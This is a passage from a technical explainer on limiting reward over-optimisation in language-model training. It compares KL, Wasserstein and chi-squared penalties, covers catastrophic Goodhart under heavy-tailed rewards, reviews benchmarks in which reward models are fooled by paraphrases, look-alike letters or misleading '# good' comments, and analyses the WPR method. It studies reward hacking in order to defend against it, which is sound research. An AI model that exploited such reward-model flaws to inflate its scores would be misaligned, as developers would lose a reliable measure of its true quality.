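### How KL bounds the reward error

KL has its own counterpart to the Lε bound. It comes from an inequality named after Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, which holds for any function g and any policy π:

E_π[g] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[ exp(g) ]

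Let g be the reward error e minus its average under the reference, multiplied by a positive number λ. Dividing by λ then gives

proxy gain − true gain ≤ min over λ > 0 of ( KL + ψ(λ) ) / λ

where ψ(λ) = log E_ref[ exp( λ(e − E_ref[e]) ) ]. The function ψ is large if the reference sometimes gives outputs with errors far above average. No ground cost appears anywhere, and the error can jump between neighbouring outputs.

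In the three-answer example, when the policy moves 0.1 of the probability from "cat" to "table", its apparent improvement is 1.6 points too high. The Donsker–Varadhan bound for this policy is 1.61, compared with 2.4 for the KL bound that uses only the range of the errors. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is tighter because it also accounts for how rarely the reference policy gives "table", the only answer with an error.

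The bound simplifies if the error is sub-Gaussian under the reference, which means that ψ(λ) ≤ λ²σ²/2 for some σ and every λ. Errors far from the average are then at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Choosing the best λ gives

proxy gain − true gain ≤ √( 2σ² · KL )

Mroueh applies the same inequality to the reward. If the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference with parameter σ, no training method can raise its average by more than √(2σ² · KL). This would explain why Gao and colleagues found that rewards follow the square root of the KL divergence. The bound relies on the reward having light tails, which is not guaranteed for most reward models because they end in a linear layer that puts no limit on the score.

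### Catastrophic Goodhart

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For a heavy-tailed error, ψ(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, so the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives no limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that no other bound based on KL alone would help. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target M and any positive budget ε, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

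The proof constructs the policy. Pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. Each of these outputs is worth more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log( 1 / P_ref(reward > t) )

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t rises.

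We can put numbers on this with a reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference, for t of at least 1, and with c = 10:

| Threshold t | Probability above t, reference | Probability above t, trained policy | KL (nats) | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 0.15 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0024 | 15 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00003 | 15 |

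The average reward rises by the same amount each time, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding t is exp(−t), the same construction raises the average by about 10 points and gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats at each of these thresholds.

Kwa and colleagues extended the theorem to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. Suppose the heavy tail comes from the error and the true reward is light-tailed. Then the policy's proxy reward can grow without limit as its KL divergence from the reference goes to zero, while its true reward ends up no higher than the reference's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

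When the reward has light tails, by contrast, any cap on KL also caps the average reward, and the possible gain goes to zero as the cap does. Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound.

Independence between error and true reward is a strong condition. Suppose the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies widely only among mediocre outputs. Selecting for very high proxy scores then yields almost only mediocre outputs with large positive errors, even though every distribution is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true reward is the most likely explanation for the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed.

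The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist within any KL limit, but not that training finds them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely grow together. They worry more about developers who hold KL at a fixed target, because training can then raise the proxy reward further by making rare exploits more extreme and letting quality fall elsewhere.

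A Wasserstein limit can rule out the policies in the table, however small their KL divergence is. If the proxy reward has a Lipschitz constant of L, duality implies that any policy that raises the average proxy reward by 15 is at a W1 distance of at least 15/L from the reference. A W1 limit below 15/L therefore excludes all three policies.

This argument fails if the ground cost has a maximum. For example, many encoders produce vectors of length 1, so no two responses are more than 2 apart. A reward with Lipschitz constant L can then vary by at most 2L, so it cannot have a heavy tail. A heavy-tailed reward therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant under this cost, and the Wasserstein bound is as uninformative as the KL bound.

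### The tails of real reward models

Whether this matters in practice depends on actual reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, a model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens each, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tail is.

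The small model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, since no developer would use random tokens as a reference policy.

Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average and had a log-probability of −1,340 under Llama. A policy that gives this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matches Llama would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 points. A policy with the same KL divergence could instead give only the best one in 600,000 of Llama's own responses, which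 would gain far more.

These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for these two models in 2024. The evidence is indirect because the tests measured the tail of the proxy reward, not the tail of the error. If the proxy is light-tailed, the error usually is too, but a heavy-tailed true reward and a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel and produce a light-tailed proxy. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

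Later work has not overturned the finding. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to stretch the rewards artificially or attack the reward model with chosen tokens.

Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both fall below the range.

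### When a KL limit is also a Wasserstein limit

A small KL divergence sometimes guarantees a small W1. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation, the share of probability that has to move, is at most √(KL/2). If no two outputs are more than D apart, each unit of probability moves at most D, so

W1 ≤ D · √( KL/2 )

In the earlier example, the inequality gives a bound of 8.5 for both the table policy, whose W1 is 7, and the kitten policy, whose W1 is 0.7. The bound is the same because it has to cover the worst direction in which the policy could have moved. It is also loose when a rare response becomes more common. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1%, Pinsker's inequality allows a W1 of 0.2 · D, twenty times the actual value.

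Sergey Bobkov and Friedrich Götze found the exact condition for a bound of this kind in 1999. In the form that Raginsky and Sason (2015), in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications*, give, two statements are equivalent:

1. Every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 is sub-Gaussian under the reference, with the same σ.
2. Every policy π satisfies W1(π, π_ref) ≤ √( 2σ² · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ).

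The inequalities above imply that a limit on KL also limits W1. Suppose every 1-Lipschitz function f is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the reference policy. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then shows that the average of f rises by at most √(2σ² · KL). W1 is the largest such rise over all 1-Lipschitz functions, so it has the same bound. Pinsker's version is the special case in which distances never exceed D, since every 1-Lipschitz function then has a range of at most D and is sub-Gaussian with σ = D/2.

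So a limit on KL also limits W1 when the reference rarely produces outputs far from its typical ones. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) extends the result to distributions with other tails, replacing the square root with a different function of KL.

For long texts, σ can be large. If the ground cost is the number of positions where two texts have different words, and the reference chose each of 50 words independently, Raginsky and Sason's results would give W1 ≤ √(25 · KL). The flipped policy from the file-server example has a KL divergence of 1.76 nats, so its W1 would be at most 6.6. Its actual W1 is 40, because the first word of the answer determines all the others. Only the cruder bound for a maximum distance of 50 applies, and it gives 47. A limit on KL therefore constrains W1 only weakly when one early choice decides the rest of a response, as it often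 does in reasoning or in a plan of action.

W1 does not bound KL divergence in general. Switching from "paracetamol" to "acetaminophen" gives a W1 of 0.02 but a KL divergence of 20.7 nats. A rarer synonym would raise the KL divergence further without changing W1.

*Tighter expected generalization error bounds via Wasserstein distance* (2021) used these relations to compare Wasserstein and KL bounds on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. The Wasserstein bounds were tighter when the loss was Lipschitz, and the KL bounds were preferable when the loss was sub-Gaussian but not Lipschitz. Much the same applies to reward errors, except that the Donsker–Varadhan bound can be tighter even for a Lipschitz error if the error varies much less under the reference than its Lipschitz constant would allow. An example is an error that is zero except for a steep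 jump at one rare output.

### Rare moves over long distances

W1's main weakness is that it limits only average movement. Under a cap of ε, a policy can leave nearly all its responses unchanged and move a share ε/D of them by a distance D. With ε = 0.1 and D = 10, that share is 1%. An assistant that answers a million questions a day could give 10,000 very different answers without exceeding the limit.

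Raising the distance to a power helps. If a policy moves a share m of its probability by a distance D, the cost before taking the root is at least m · Dᵖ, and a cap of ε on Wp requires this to be at most εᵖ. The share is therefore at most (ε/D)ᵖ:

| Cap of 0.1 on | Largest share that can move by 10 | Answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| W2 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| W4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
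| W∞ (the longest move) | none | 0 |

The power p in the Wasserstein distance Wp matters most if harm grows faster than distance. Suppose the harm from a changed answer is the square of the distance it moved. Under a W1 cap of ε, a policy can move a share ε/D of its answers by a distance D. The average harm is then (ε/D) · D², or εD, which grows without limit as D grows. A W2 cap of ε keeps the average harm at ε² or below.

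Raising the power p in Wp doesn't restrict short moves. A Wp cap of 0.1 lets every response move by 0.1 whatever the value of p, so if the encoder places a dangerous answer within 0.1 of the original response, the cap doesn't prevent the policy from switching to it. High powers are also harder to enforce, because the distance then depends on rare, large moves, which samples are likely to miss. If one response in 10,000 has changed drastically, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 doesn't include any of the changed responses.

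KL is also an average and has a similar weakness. A KL limit of 3.6 nats, which is enough to allow choosing the best of 100 responses, would also let a policy give a response about 31% of the time when the reference gives it once in a million.

### Chi-squared limits

Some researchers accept that KL is too weak but replace it with a stricter measure of probability ratios instead of a distance. The usual candidate is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

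χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − 1

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, and χ² averages the ratio itself. For the response whose probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.01, the ratio is 10,000 and its logarithm is 9.2. The KL divergence is 0.08, and χ² is about 100. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² rises from about 100,000 to a billion over the three rows, while KL falls towards zero.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the reward error:

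proxy gain − true gain ≤ √( χ² · variance of the error under the reference )

This bound requires only that the error have finite variance, so it covers many heavy-tailed errors for which a KL limit fails. It also depends on the reward model's average error on the reference's responses. Developers have some control over that error, since training the reward model on those responses should keep it small. χ² measures how well this accuracy carries over to a new policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) base their case for χ² on this argument in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

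Their method, χPO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the formula for the best KL-penalised policy to train directly on preference pairs. χPO replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in DPO with the ratio plus its logarithm, which amounts to penalising both χ² and KL. If rewards lie between 0 and R, this mixed penalty keeps the ratio below roughly 1 + R/β, whereas a KL penalty alone allows up to exp(R/β). When R/β is 10, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

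Huang and colleagues give an example with a safe response, which has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 0.5, and two rare responses, each with a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference comparisons. One rare response is good, with a reward of 1, and the other is bad, with a reward of 0. All other responses have a reward of 0. About one time in seven, neither rare response appears in the data, and the learned reward model may then swap their rewards. In that case, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the bad response 96% of the time. The policy with the mixed penalty gives it 0.5% of the time and almost always chooses the safe response. A larger β would prevent the KL policy's failure but keep it too close to the reference, which often gives responses with a reward of 0. A Wasserstein limit would help only if the ground cost placed the bad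 response far from the responses it replaced.

They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise online posts, with GPT-4o judging its summaries against a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO is far more robust to a badly chosen β or to too much training. But the same β is a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, so the lower rows don't compare equally strict limits. With the best setting for each method, the difference is within the margin of error.

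Laidlaw and colleagues derived a guarantee from the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

If r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63 standard deviations. This holds even if the error is not smooth or bounded. There may be no policy for which the guaranteed gain is positive, but if training finds one, its true reward is higher than the reference policy's.

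In experiments using the best strength for each penalty, χ² gave higher true reward than KL in four of five environments (traffic control, insulin dosing, a small grid world and language-model training). KL did better in the fifth, a pandemic simulation. For the language model, the true reward was 16.94 with χ², 16.81 with KL, 16.37 for the reference and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between KL runs, so most of the benefit came from using either penalty.

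Zhang, Li and colleagues generalised the approach with Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and log(1 + χ²) as the member of order 2. They proved that for any order above 1, a cap on the divergence keeps the proxy gain finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The best policy under such a cap gives no probability to outputs whose reward is below a threshold, and reweights the rest by a power of the amount by which their reward exceeds it. Under a KL cap, the weights are exponential in the reward instead. In their experiments with artificial heavy tails and token attacks, higher orders reduced proxy inflation and kept the proxy closer to the true reward.

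The χ² and Wasserstein bounds rest on different assumptions about the reward model. The χ² bound requires the reward model to be accurate on average for the reference's outputs, which developers can check by collecting more human judgements of those outputs. The Wasserstein bound requires the reward model's error to change slowly with the distance between outputs, including outputs the reference never produces. However, a Wasserstein limit permits new outputs that are close in meaning to old ones, which χ² penalises even more heavily than KL does. Switching from "paracetamol" to "acetaminophen" has a χ² of about one billion, the same as switching to the wrong dose.

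## Measurements: do reward errors vary smoothly with meaning?

The Lε bound is useful only if responses that are close in ground cost have similar reward errors. Researchers can't measure these errors directly, but they can make small edits to a response to learn how the error changes. If an edit preserves the meaning and the true reward, any change in the score is a change in the error. If an edit makes a right answer wrong, the true reward falls, and the error rises unless the score falls at least as much. If a reward model's errors were smooth, its score would barely change when a response was reworded but would drop sharply when a mistake was introduced.

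### Rewording without a change in meaning

RewardBench is a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) edited its questions and responses in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. The table gives the accuracy of three of them before and after some of the edits. Guessing would score 50%.

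| Edit | Skywork-Reward 8B (%) | InternLM2-Reward 20B (%) | Skywork-Critic 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation marks | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 93 → 92 |
| Code with shorter names and no spare spaces | 93 → 91 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 96 |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Right and wrong maths answers swap formats | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking ones | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
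| Comments "# bad" in right code, "# good" in wrong code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

The models handle some edits well and others very badly, and larger models are not reliably more robust. A language model wrote the paraphrases and might have changed the meaning, so some of the drop may be legitimate, though probably only a little. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used a similar procedure with GPT-4.1, and a manual check found that 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the meaning. Newer reward models may also be less fragile than these ten.

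The paraphrases and look-alike letters changed the prompt as well as the responses, which matters for L. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding the same constant to every score for one prompt leaves all comparisons within that prompt unchanged. It also leaves L unchanged for that prompt, so a score that shifts when only the prompt is reworded need not weaken the bound. The edits to code comments and maths formats changed only the responses, and they still caused some of the largest drops.

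Accuracy can also hide score changes that matter. If rewording raises the scores of both responses by three points, their ranking stays the same, but a policy can gain three points by rewording its answers. Wu and colleagues found large changes in raw scores for some edits that barely affected accuracy.

*DynaCF* (2026) defines a more direct measure. It edits the formatting, length or tone of the preferred response, keeps the prompt and the other response fixed, and records how much the gap between the two scores changes. Since the other response's score stays the same, the change in the gap equals the change in the edited response's score, and therefore in its error. Dividing this change by the ground cost of the edit would give a lower bound on L.

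### Small edits that make an answer wrong

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of right and wrong responses. For factual questions, maths and code, GPT-4o wrote both responses, so a reward model could not pick the right one just by favouring the better writer. Each response came in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. The model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly 74.7% of the time when both responses had the same style. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, its accuracy fell to 46.6% overall, and was 30.7% on code and 28.4% on maths.

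One of their examples is a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model scored the correct sentence 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but the score only fell to 4.47. Because the score is so smooth here, it barely changes when the sentence becomes wrong, so the reward error jumps.

Suppose the correct sentence should score 5 points higher than the wrong one. The error then differs by about 5 between them. If the encoder places the two sentences 0.1 apart, L must be at least 5/0.1 = 50. With a Wasserstein limit of 0.2, the bound guarantees only that the proxy overstates the improvement by at most 50 · 0.2 = 10 points.

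The limit would also let the policy switch every answer from the correct sentence to the wrong one, which uses only half of the allowed distance. Training would not favor this switch, because the wrong sentence scores slightly lower. But Liu and colleagues also tried a longer version of the wrong sentence, which scored 4.66. If the encoder places that version within 0.2 of the correct sentence, training can raise the proxy reward by switching every answer to the longer version.

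A more recent and encouraging result comes from *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), which studies a reward from a "distinguisher", a model that judges how hard a response is to tell apart from a genuine one. The test used 100 correct responses in each of four areas: common-sense questions, school maths, programs and database queries. A fixed rule then made the smallest edit that would make each response wrong, such as replacing == with != in a program. The correct version got the higher reward in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons, and the mistakes lowered the reward more than adding a harmless prefix did.

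These edits often leave a final answer that contradicts the working above it, so the distinguisher may have detected the contradiction rather than the mistake. Ranking the two versions correctly is also not enough to make the error smooth, because the proxy reward has to fall by about as much as the true reward.

### Do embedding distances follow meaning?

Most studies of embeddings report cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 · (1 − cosine similarity)).

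Sentence encoders are known to handle negation poorly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in "may be available" and "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity under the encoder SONAR is 0.96, a distance of 0.28. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98 and reduces the distance to 0.20. A W1 limit of 0.25 would therefore block the harmless change and allow the one that reverses the meaning.

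That is a single example, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) offers a general explanation, which is that similarity is usually defined mainly by topic, and negation doesn't change the topic. Opposites have a related problem because encoders learn from context. "Hot" and "cold" occur in the same contexts, so they can end up as close as synonyms. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) cites evidence that this persists in modern transformer embeddings. A ground cost built from token embeddings, like the one Na and colleagues use, could inherit the problem.

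Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 of them could retrieve text with the right numerical details. They averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They did best on decimals such as 0.5, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) examined 24 models, and in 19 of them similarity followed the way numbers are written more closely than their value. The earlier medical example was therefore realistic in assuming that an encoder might place "500 mg" very close to "5,000 mg".

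In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) built 939 Python tasks, each with a description, a correct function and up to four copies containing a single bug. They ran every function to confirm that the correct ones passed their tests and the buggy ones failed them. Across 23 embedding set-ups, a buggy copy was at least as close to the description as the correct function in 44.3% of comparisons. This rate stayed between 39.5% and 47.5% whether the bug changed one character or more than twenty.

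Those are distances from a description to code, while a Wasserstein limit on a coding model would use distances from one program to another. Two other studies measured these:

| Change to the code | Changes what the code does? | Cosine distance (1 − similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming one variable | no | 0.0008 |
| Reformatting | no | 0.0045 |
| Lengthening comments from 184 to 801 characters | no | 0.033 |
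| Fixing a security flaw | yes | typically 0.01–0.03 |

The harmless edits come from *CreativeBench* (2026) and the security fixes from *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026). The two papers used different encoders, so the comparison is rough, but longer comments seem to move a program about as far as removing a vulnerability does.

L depends heavily on the choice of encoder. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 14 code embedding models in *Lost in the Latent Space* and found that models with similar retrieval performance can react very differently to the same harmless edit. L measured with one encoder is therefore a poor guide to L with another.

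### Estimates of the Lipschitz constant

Direct estimates are scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, made one for reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. For 1,000 chains, they divided the change in score between neighbouring steps by the distance between the steps, then averaged the results. The average was 0.333 for an ordinary model and 0.274 for one trained with temporal differences, a method that makes the score of each step agree with the scores of later steps. The smoother model was also better at picking correct answers from many attempts.

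Neither figure can serve as L in the bound. Both are averages, whereas L is a maximum, and both measure changes in the score, not in its error. They also compare successive steps of the same answer instead of alternative answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues describe their "distance" as cosine similarity, which is larger for steps that are more alike. If they used cosine similarity itself, their ratio isn't a slope.

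An average slope can be far below the maximum. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) measured how the expected quality of a continuation, judged by its log-likelihood, changes with a model's next-token distribution. The best-fitting slope was 0.04, but the 95th percentile of the local slopes was 1.5, almost forty times as large. Even the steepest slope in a sample is only a lower bound on L, because a pair outside the sample may be steeper.

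Many reward models compute the proxy reward as w · h(y) plus a constant, where h(y) is the model's last internal vector for the response y and w is a fixed vector of weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scores of two responses differ by at most the length of w times the distance between their internal vectors. If developers use that distance as the ground cost, the length of w is an exact upper bound on the proxy's Lipschitz constant. The error has no such bound, because when a right and a wrong answer have nearly the same internal vector, their scores are nearly equal but their true rewards are not.

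### Training smoother reward models

Wu and colleagues reduced the sensitivity to rewording by adding a term to the training loss:

(score of response − human rating)² + α · (score of response − score of its paraphrase)²

With α = 10, their edits lowered accuracy by an average of 8.7 points instead of 16.6 on difficult chat questions, and by 15.8 points instead of 20.7 on reasoning. The training used only paraphrases, yet the model also became more robust to other edits. Accuracy on the unedited difficult chat questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. When Wu and colleagues used the reward models to improve a language model's answers, an AI judge preferred the answers produced with the more robust reward model in up to 59% of cases.

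This penalty applies only to pairs with the same meaning, so it pushes the error towards varying smoothly with meaning. Other methods smooth the score more broadly. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) penalises jumps in the score from one token to the next, and *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalises changes in reward that are out of proportion to changes in the state of an environment. Such smoothing makes sense when an agent gradually approaches a goal, but the true reward jumps at a word like "not" or a wrong digit in a dose. A penalty that flattens the proxy there makes the error steeper. The first paper acknowledges a possible trade-off between smoothness and accuracy at informative tokens.

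### Redesigning the ground cost

If embeddings place a right answer next to a wrong one, developers can choose a different ground cost. The error e has a Lipschitz constant of at most L whenever

d(x, y) ≥ |e(x) − e(y)| / L for every pair of responses x and y.

So the cost has to be large wherever the errors differ a lot, and may be larger than necessary elsewhere.

Developers who knew the reward error for every response could set the distance between two responses equal to the difference in their errors, which gives L = 1. But they could then subtract the errors from the proxy reward and would not need a limit. Developers who knew only a bound on how much errors can differ could place all responses equally far apart, but the limit would then restrict paraphrasing a response as much as reversing its meaning.

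A useful distance lies between these extremes. To define it, developers need to know which differences between responses can come with different reward errors, but not which response is right. In the Schrödinger example, they could add 5 to the distance whenever two answers name different physical concepts. The correct and incorrect sentences would then be 5.1 apart, and the slope between them would fall from 50 to 0.98. If no other pair is steeper, a limit of 0.2 now caps the overstatement at about 0.2 points instead of 10. The policy could move at most 4% of its probability from the correct sentence to the wrong one, but could still move probability between paraphrases as easily as before. The drawback is that the limit restricts corrections just as tightly, because the distance from the wrong sentence to the correct one is the same.

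A transport cost that only separates right answers from wrong ones would not fix the errors that Wu and colleagues found. If a reward model overrates a certain format, the cost must also separate responses that differ only in format. Developers can measure these errors without human judges by rewording responses and recording how the scores change.

The cost can be improved in several ways. Counter-fitting pushes opposites apart and pulls synonyms together, but *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that it depends on ready-made lists of both. Embeddings may already encode negation. In the image-text models that *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined, adding "not" shifts a text's embedding by 31% of the embedding's length in a fairly consistent direction, although the similarity score makes poor use of this shift. A cost that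 gives more weight to that direction could separate sentences from their negations. For numbers, *TabEmbed* (2026) found that an encoder trained on tables follows conditions such as "revenue greater than 500" much better than a general-purpose encoder does.

Developers could also learn the transport cost from the errors. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) trains embeddings so that the distances between them follow differences in known scores. It uses the median slope in the training data as its target for L, so it does not aim to cap the steepest slope. To apply this method to reward errors, developers would need human ratings on the same scale as the proxy reward, for enough pairs of similar responses to show where the error jumps. Ratings of the reference policy's responses may not be enough, since a Wasserstein limit also allows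 responses that the reference never gives.

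## Language models trained with a Wasserstein penalty

Na and colleagues ran the main experiments on language models and presented their method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. WPR keeps the standard reward training but replaces the KL penalty with a Wasserstein distance between next-token distributions.

### The objective

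Let π and π_ref be the next-token distributions of the policy and the reference policy at one position. WPR maximises the average of

Σ over positions of ( reward at that position − β · W̃(π, π_ref) )

where W̃ is the Sinkhorn distance between the two next-token distributions. The ground cost C(i, j) is the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of tokens i and j. These embeddings come from the reference policy and stay fixed during training.

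The Sinkhorn distance adds an entropy term to the cost of moving probability:

W̃(π, π_ref) = min over Γ of { Σ Γ(i, j) · C(i, j) + (1/λ) · Σ Γ(i, j) · ( log Γ(i, j) − 1 ) }

The coupling Γ must still have π as its row sums and π_ref as its column sums. The new term is lower when Γ spreads probability over many moves, so the best coupling is slightly blurred. A large λ makes the blur small and brings the result close to W1. (This λ is unrelated to the price per unit of distance in the earlier dual formula.)

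The entropy term makes the best coupling unique and gives it a simple form. Let φ(i) be a multiplier for the condition that row i sums to π(i), and ψ(j) a multiplier for the condition that column j sums to π_ref(j). The Lagrangian is

Σ Γ(i, j) · ( C(i, j) − φ(i) − ψ(j) ) + (1/λ) · Σ Γ(i, j) · ( log Γ(i, j) − 1 ) + Σ φ(i) · π(i) + Σ ψ(j) · π_ref(j)

Setting its derivative with respect to Γ(i, j) to zero gives

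Γ(i, j) = exp(λφ(i)) · exp(−λC(i, j)) · exp(λψ(j))

The multipliers are the dual variables of the transport problem, and φ(i) measures how much the distance grows as the policy puts more probability on token i. WPR subtracts β · φ(i) from the reward whenever the policy writes token i. This gives an ordinary reward for each token, so developers can train with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this step.

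### Computing the penalty

Write u(i) for exp(λφ(i)), v(j) for exp(λψ(j)) and K(i, j) for exp(−λC(i, j)), so that Γ(i, j) = u(i) · K(i, j) · v(j). The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm starts with every u and v equal to 1 and repeats two steps:

1. Set u(i) = π(i) / Σ K(i, j) · v(j), which makes every row sum correct.
2. Set v(j) = π_ref(j) / Σ K(i, j) · u(i), which makes every column sum correct and slightly disturbs the rows.

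The disturbance shrinks with each round until both sets of sums are right. Every step multiplies a matrix by a vector, which graphics processors do quickly.

The matrix K has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so it would still be too large to use at every position of every response. Before training, Na and colleagues therefore keep only the distances from each token to its 512 nearest neighbours and set all other entries of K to zero, which is equivalent to giving those pairs an infinite ground cost. During training, they keep the 128 most likely tokens of each policy and the token that the policy generated, and put all remaining probability on a single dummy token, so each distribution has at most 258 entries.

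With four A100 processors and a model of 2 billion parameters, the penalty takes 0.117 hours per 1,000 training steps, compared with 0.005 hours for KL. Other parts of training take most of the time, so the total rises by only 2.5%, from 4.48 to 4.59 hours. Peak memory use on one processor rises more sharply, from 64 to 79 gigabytes, mainly because of the stored distances.

### The sign of the penalty

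Since u(i) = exp(λφ(i)), the dual variable for token i is φ(i) = (1/λ) · log u(i). Na and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign in their main text and algorithm. Their appendix contains the derivation above and defines u as exp(λφ), but it also ends with the minus sign, which does not follow from that definition.

The error seems to come from *Fast Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters* (Cuturi and Doucet, 2013), from which Na and colleagues take the formula. That paper has the same minus sign, although its dual problem implies a plus. Later work on the same method has the plus sign. The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) gives u = exp(φ/ε), where ε is 1/λ, and *A Smoothed Dual Approach for Variational Wasserstein Problems* (2015) gives the gradient of the distance as a positive multiple of log u.

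The kitten and table policies from the three-answer example illustrate the effect of the sign. The reference gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, which the kitten policy gives to "kitten" and the table policy gives to "table". With λ = 100, the best coupling for the kitten policy leaves 0.1 at "cat" and moves 0.7 from "cat" to "kitten". The formula for Γ then gives φ("kitten") − φ("cat") = 1 + (ln 7)/100, or about 1.02. For the table policy, the same calculation gives φ("table") − φ("cat") as about 10.02.

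| Extra penalty compared with answering "cat", before multiplying by β | "kitten", under the kitten policy | "table", under the table policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Sinkhorn, plus sign | 1.02 | 10.02 |
| Sinkhorn, minus sign as printed | −1.02 | −10.02 |

With the plus sign, training discourages the answer the policy gives too often, ten times as strongly for "table" as for "kitten". The minus sign would reward the policy for moving further from the reference, with the largest rewards for the longest moves.

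The experiments probably used the correct sign, because Na and colleagues found that the Wasserstein penalty rose with the KL penalty during training, with a correlation of 0.92. The reversed sign should have produced a negative correlation. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should still use the plus sign.

### Why the gradient is right

The Sinkhorn distance equals the average of φ under the policy plus a leftover term:

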